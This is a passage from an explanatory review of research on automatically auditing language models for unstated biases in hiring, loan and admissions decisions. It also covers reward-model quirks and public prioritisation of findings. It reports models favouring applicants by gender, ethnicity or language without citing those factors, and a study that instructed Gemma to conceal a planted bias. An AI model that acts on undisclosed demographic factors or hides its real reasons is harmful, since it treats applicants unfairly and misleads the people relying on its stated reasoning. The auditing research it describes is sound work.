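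The Spanish result is harder to interpret because the pairs sometimes added work such as translating technical documents, so QwQ-32B may have been responding to the extra experience. The researchers tested four other models on 200 pairs per language to see whether any second language would have the same effect. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points, French changed it by −0.5 to 2.0, German by −2.5 to 1.0, and Mandarin by 0 to 5.5. They take this as a sign that the models responded partly to ethnicity or culture. The evidence is weak, since none of these effects remained significant after the full correction and QwQ-32B was not among the four models.

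About a third of the 52 biases have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, although all 52 passed a much stricter test. This is because Arcuschin and colleagues calculated the intervals with a formula for two unrelated samples, which ignores the pairing.

The results leave out some of the largest effects because the models cited them in their responses. In a follow-up hiring test, better English raised acceptance by 21.5 points, but 79% of responses gave it as a reason. The pipeline also reported no biases for Grok 4.1 Fast in admissions, mainly because that model so often discussed demographic factors. In one response, Grok inferred from an applicant's name that she probably belonged to a minority and wrote that this "adds diversity value". Someone auditing for discrimination should keep both stated and unstated effects, because a stated reason can be just as discriminatory as a hidden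 one.

### Why the effects favoured women and minorities

In the six models other than Grok, all 22 gender effects favoured women and all 21 effects of race, ethnicity or religion favoured the minority. Grok's three effects were in the same direction. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that developers may have overcorrected when training models not to disadvantage these groups, but stress that they have no direct evidence for this. One way to test it would be to compare models before and after that training.

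They also warn that confounding may affect the apparent direction of a bias. A woman's name on a résumé, for instance, might have a different effect from a stereotypically female occupation. The hiring task used a single technology job, so it can't show whether the models would also favour women applying to be nurses. Some pairs signalled race by adding membership of a historically Black fraternity, which a model might value as an achievement.

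Confounding is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the pattern appeared in several developers' models and in all three tasks. Gao and colleagues tested recent models on pairs in which only the names differed, and their results were mostly in the same direction.

### Planted biases, repeated runs and human annotators

To check whether the pipeline finds real biases, the researchers planted some in Gemma 3 27B through its instructions. They used 20 concepts, each in both directions, and told the model to hide the bias in half of the tests and to state it openly in the other half. The pipeline detected 34 of the 40 hidden biases (85%), always in the right direction, and correctly filtered out all 40 open ones. It missed the other six because GPT-5-mini misclassified related words in ordinary financial reasoning as an admission of bias.

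This tested strong biases, since the model's instructions were to "always" approve one kind of applicant and reject the other, so the 85% is weak evidence about biases of 3 points. The pipeline had also proposed all 20 concepts in an earlier run, so the 85% doesn't measure how often o3 would fail to propose the right concept.

A single audit might miss biases that repeated runs would find. The researchers ran the loan task five times on Gemma 3 12B. The pipeline found an effect of gender in all five runs, effects of English proficiency and formal tone in four runs each, and an effect of minority ethnicity in two. No two runs gave opposite results.

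In another check, they had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite the hiring pairs for nine concepts three times. The direction of each effect stayed the same, but the size sometimes varied considerably. One gender effect was 2.0 points in two of the versions and 0.2 in the third. The pipeline had not reported five of the nine concepts, including skill with Microsoft Office, as biases. The effects of those five averaged about 2.0 points, slightly more than the 1.6 for the four it had reported. A concept's absence from the results is therefore poor evidence that it has no effect.

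Two of the researchers also read 100 responses and judged whether each cited a given concept as a reason. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.74, where 1 is perfect. GPT-5-mini matched their consensus 84% of the time. Its errors were more often detecting a stated reason where there was none, which causes the pipeline to miss biases rather than report false ones.

### What the search misses

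The pipeline can test a concept only if o3 proposes it or an auditor adds it by hand. It shows o3 only 30 documents per task, and a rare detail may not appear in any of them. An auditor can add only concepts they already suspect.

The strict correction can also hide small effects. With typical sample sizes and a fifth of pairs discordant, the smallest effect the pipeline can reliably detect is 4 to 5 points. That is larger than the average effect it reported, so it probably missed many others of similar size.

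In one experiment, Arcuschin and colleagues tested 281 concepts on Gemma 2 9B, which lowered the significance threshold to about 0.0002. Being female raised loan approvals by 2.2 points (p = 0.003), and being African American by 1.8 points (p = 0.002). The researchers concluded that the demographic biases reported in an earlier study did not appear in this task. A safer conclusion is that the test was too strict to tell, since both effects would have been significant if tested alone and were in the same direction as in the main results.

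Because the pipeline discards borderline results, the number of biases it finds is a lower bound. The researchers describe their effect sizes as lower bounds for the same reason, but this doesn't follow. Effects that pass such a strict threshold are disproportionately those that chance has exaggerated, so a repeat audit would probably find smaller ones.

Another problem is that the pipeline does not recognise proxies. If a model justifies a rejection by citing an activity common in one ethnic group, the pipeline will count ethnicity as unstated, even though a careful reader might recognise the hint.

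### Letting the model's own outputs suggest what to test

Starting from the audited model's outputs can reveal concepts that o3 would not propose. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) did this in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* for a reward model, which scores answers during chatbot training. They showed a language model sets of answers with their scores and asked which features were more common in the high-scoring ones. They then tested each feature with matched pairs, kept the most promising features, asked for variations on those and repeated the process. A feature counted as a bias if the reward model preferred answers that had it but Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judge, preferred answers without it.

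The search found that the reward model often gave higher scores to answers with three spaces between words, a bias few auditors would think to test for. The search started from one answer with a typing error. It then tried misspellings and repeated words, which lowered the score, and then extra spaces, which raised it. Of the 17 biases the search proposed, 10 replicated on new data.

Wang and colleagues also reduced the problem of imperfect pairs by having models from three companies write separate sets. An effect that appears in all three sets is less likely to come from one model's writing habits. Their method still can't propose a feature that is missing from every sampled answer, although later variations can introduce new ones. In a hiring audit, an auditor could similarly show the proposing model some accepted and rejected résumés, then test its suggestions on different résumés.

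Other systems use different starting points. *BiasScope* (2026) expands a list of known biases in models that grade text by studying the grader's mistakes. *RewardExplainer* (2026) considers only cases where a reward model disagrees with human preferences, then tests whether the suspected feature affects the score. *Contrastive Analysis of Linguistic Representations in Large Language Model Outputs* (2026) looks for differences in the text that models write, such as subtle condescension, without a predefined list of words. These systems mostly concern text quality, so they show how an auditor might widen the search but not how well it would work on loans or job applications.

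### Deciding which findings matter

None of these systems can decide whether a factor is legitimate. Speaking Spanish may be a real advantage in a job with Spanish-speaking customers. A formal tone seems irrelevant to repaying a loan, but a lender with past records could check whether it predicts default. Even if it does, someone has to decide whether that justifies disadvantaging people who write informally.

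Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, asked the public to help set priorities. They first had GPT-5.4 make everyday choices while playing people of different races, genders or political views. They found 506 scenarios in which its choices differed by group, such as whether to give a feverish child medicine or call a nurse. Some of these are probably false alarms, because the researchers could retry a failed scenario up to three times and did not correct for the retries. With four attempts at the 0.05 level for each of 804 combinations of activity and attribute, chance could produce about 150 false alarms.

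The researchers then showed 500 people pairs of these cases and asked which one more urgently needed review. Participants cared more about high stakes and broad relevance than about the size of the gap. They did not always recognise stereotypes as a problem. In one scenario where the model met a stranger, it set off an outdoor siren more often when playing a woman. One participant objected that this portrayed women as too fearful, while another thought it was realistic.
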